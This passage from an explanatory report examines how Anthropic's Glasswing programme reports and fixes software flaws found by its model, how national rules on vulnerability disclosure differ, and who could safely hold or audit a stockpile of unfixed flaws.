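The other 412 patched flaws still had a different status. Anthropic does not explain the delay, though it may be partly because the company waits weeks after a patch before publishing details. The 629 figure is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, but even that is only 12% of the reports. Garrity's broader point, that far more flaws have been found than repaired, still holds.

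Garrity's interpretation of the duplicates is weaker. The ledger listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same bugs while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matches another of its own. The number rose because the company discovered that it had counted many bugs twice, which is embarrassing but is little evidence of rediscovery. Bugs that somebody else already knew of are listed as "withdrawn" instead. The 419 withdrawals are not all errors, since they also include findings whose text Anthropic edited, and any edit produces a new hash.

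Anthropic did not answer Poireault's questions before *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) was published. It has since dealt with some of the complaints without naming VulnCheck. The FreeBSD flaw was on the dashboard by 2 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged its overdue reports and set a new date for publishing them. It still attributes the slow pace to a shortage of people to check findings. The dashboard's glossary still defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact.

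Garrity could find these problems because Anthropic published enough to reveal contradictions in its own account, and public records outside the ledger also helped. Garrity's own list had 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 that the dashboard counted, and only two of those flaws had been exploited. A developer that published only its successes would have been much harder to criticise.

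### What governments can demand

A government can learn of a flaw from a developer, find it with its own model, or require others to report it. Countries differ in what their governments may then do with the flaw.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, officials from several departments weigh the value of fixing it against its value for spying, policing or military operations. They either tell the vendor about the flaw or keep it secret, and they review the secret flaws each year. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but did not say how many it had kept secret.

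The process binds only agencies, so Anthropic does not have to submit anything to it. But the Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Computing. Some of those systems surely run commercial software that others also use. If the Pentagon finds a new flaw in that software, officials could decide to keep it secret, and the vendor would not know about the decision.

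Since September 2021, China has required firms that make software and network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, about an extremely serious flaw. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that the ministry passes reports to bodies connected with China's intelligence service.

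These rules make it harder to help the firms that Glasswing left out. If Anthropic told a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw in its router, the ministry would have the details two days later, long before most owners could install a fix. Staying silent would leave the owners exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

The European Union requires less. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must give more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty does not cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and volunteers who give their software away, like Larder's, are generally not manufacturers under the act. Regulators therefore learn almost nothing from these reports about what a restricted model has found.

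European reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that ENISA had gained access to Mythos Preview in early June. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), ENISA had lost that access by 19 June because of the same US export order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government was therefore able to undo Anthropic's decision to help a European public body within weeks. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the preview version.

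### Who should hold the unfixed flaws

Anthropic holds details of thousands of unfixed flaws, and its partners probably hold many more. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warns that such a collection could become a target in itself. Anyone who stole it would not need the model, because the documents behind the hashes already describe where each flaw is and how to trigger it.

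A similar case involved a single flaw in Windows. According to press reports, the NSA had exploited the flaw for more than five years when it learned that hackers might have stolen its tool for doing so. The agency told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The hackers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt hospitals across Britain. The NSA had kept the flaw secret deliberately, whereas Anthropic wants the flaws it knows about fixed, but a thief could exploit stolen flaws in either case.

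A government could also order a developer to hand over its collection of unfixed flaws, or to delay reporting one while the government's spies used it. No public evidence shows that this has happened to Anthropic. A larger collection is more tempting, so the best protection is to get the flaws fixed. Sending reports faster helps only if maintainers can act on them. Otherwise it puts copies in hundreds of inboxes that are probably less secure than Anthropic's own systems.

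When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body would not be selling a model, so it would have less reason to favour impressive findings or important customers. It could warn firms excluded by a developer's terms and tell the public when a developer missed a deadline. CERT/CC has coordinated reports between finders and vendors for decades, and IBBIS already controls access to sensitive data from the Paraphrase Project.

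A custodian that kept a full copy of the findings would create one more place to steal them from. Any custodian would need the same scarce experts who already cannot keep up with Anthropic's candidates. The government of the country where it was based could also make demands of it, just as it can of a company.

A custodian might do better to check findings than to store them. It could pick 50 ledger entries at random and ask to read the documents behind them in private. Because the hashes are already public, Anthropic could not swap in better findings after seeing the custodian's picks. If a tenth of the entries were worthless, a sample of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of missing them all. The custodian would know far more than the public does about the quality of the hidden findings after reading less than 1% of them. It would learn nothing about flaws that Anthropic had never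 entered in the ledger, and to look for those it would need access to the company's internal records or to the model itself.
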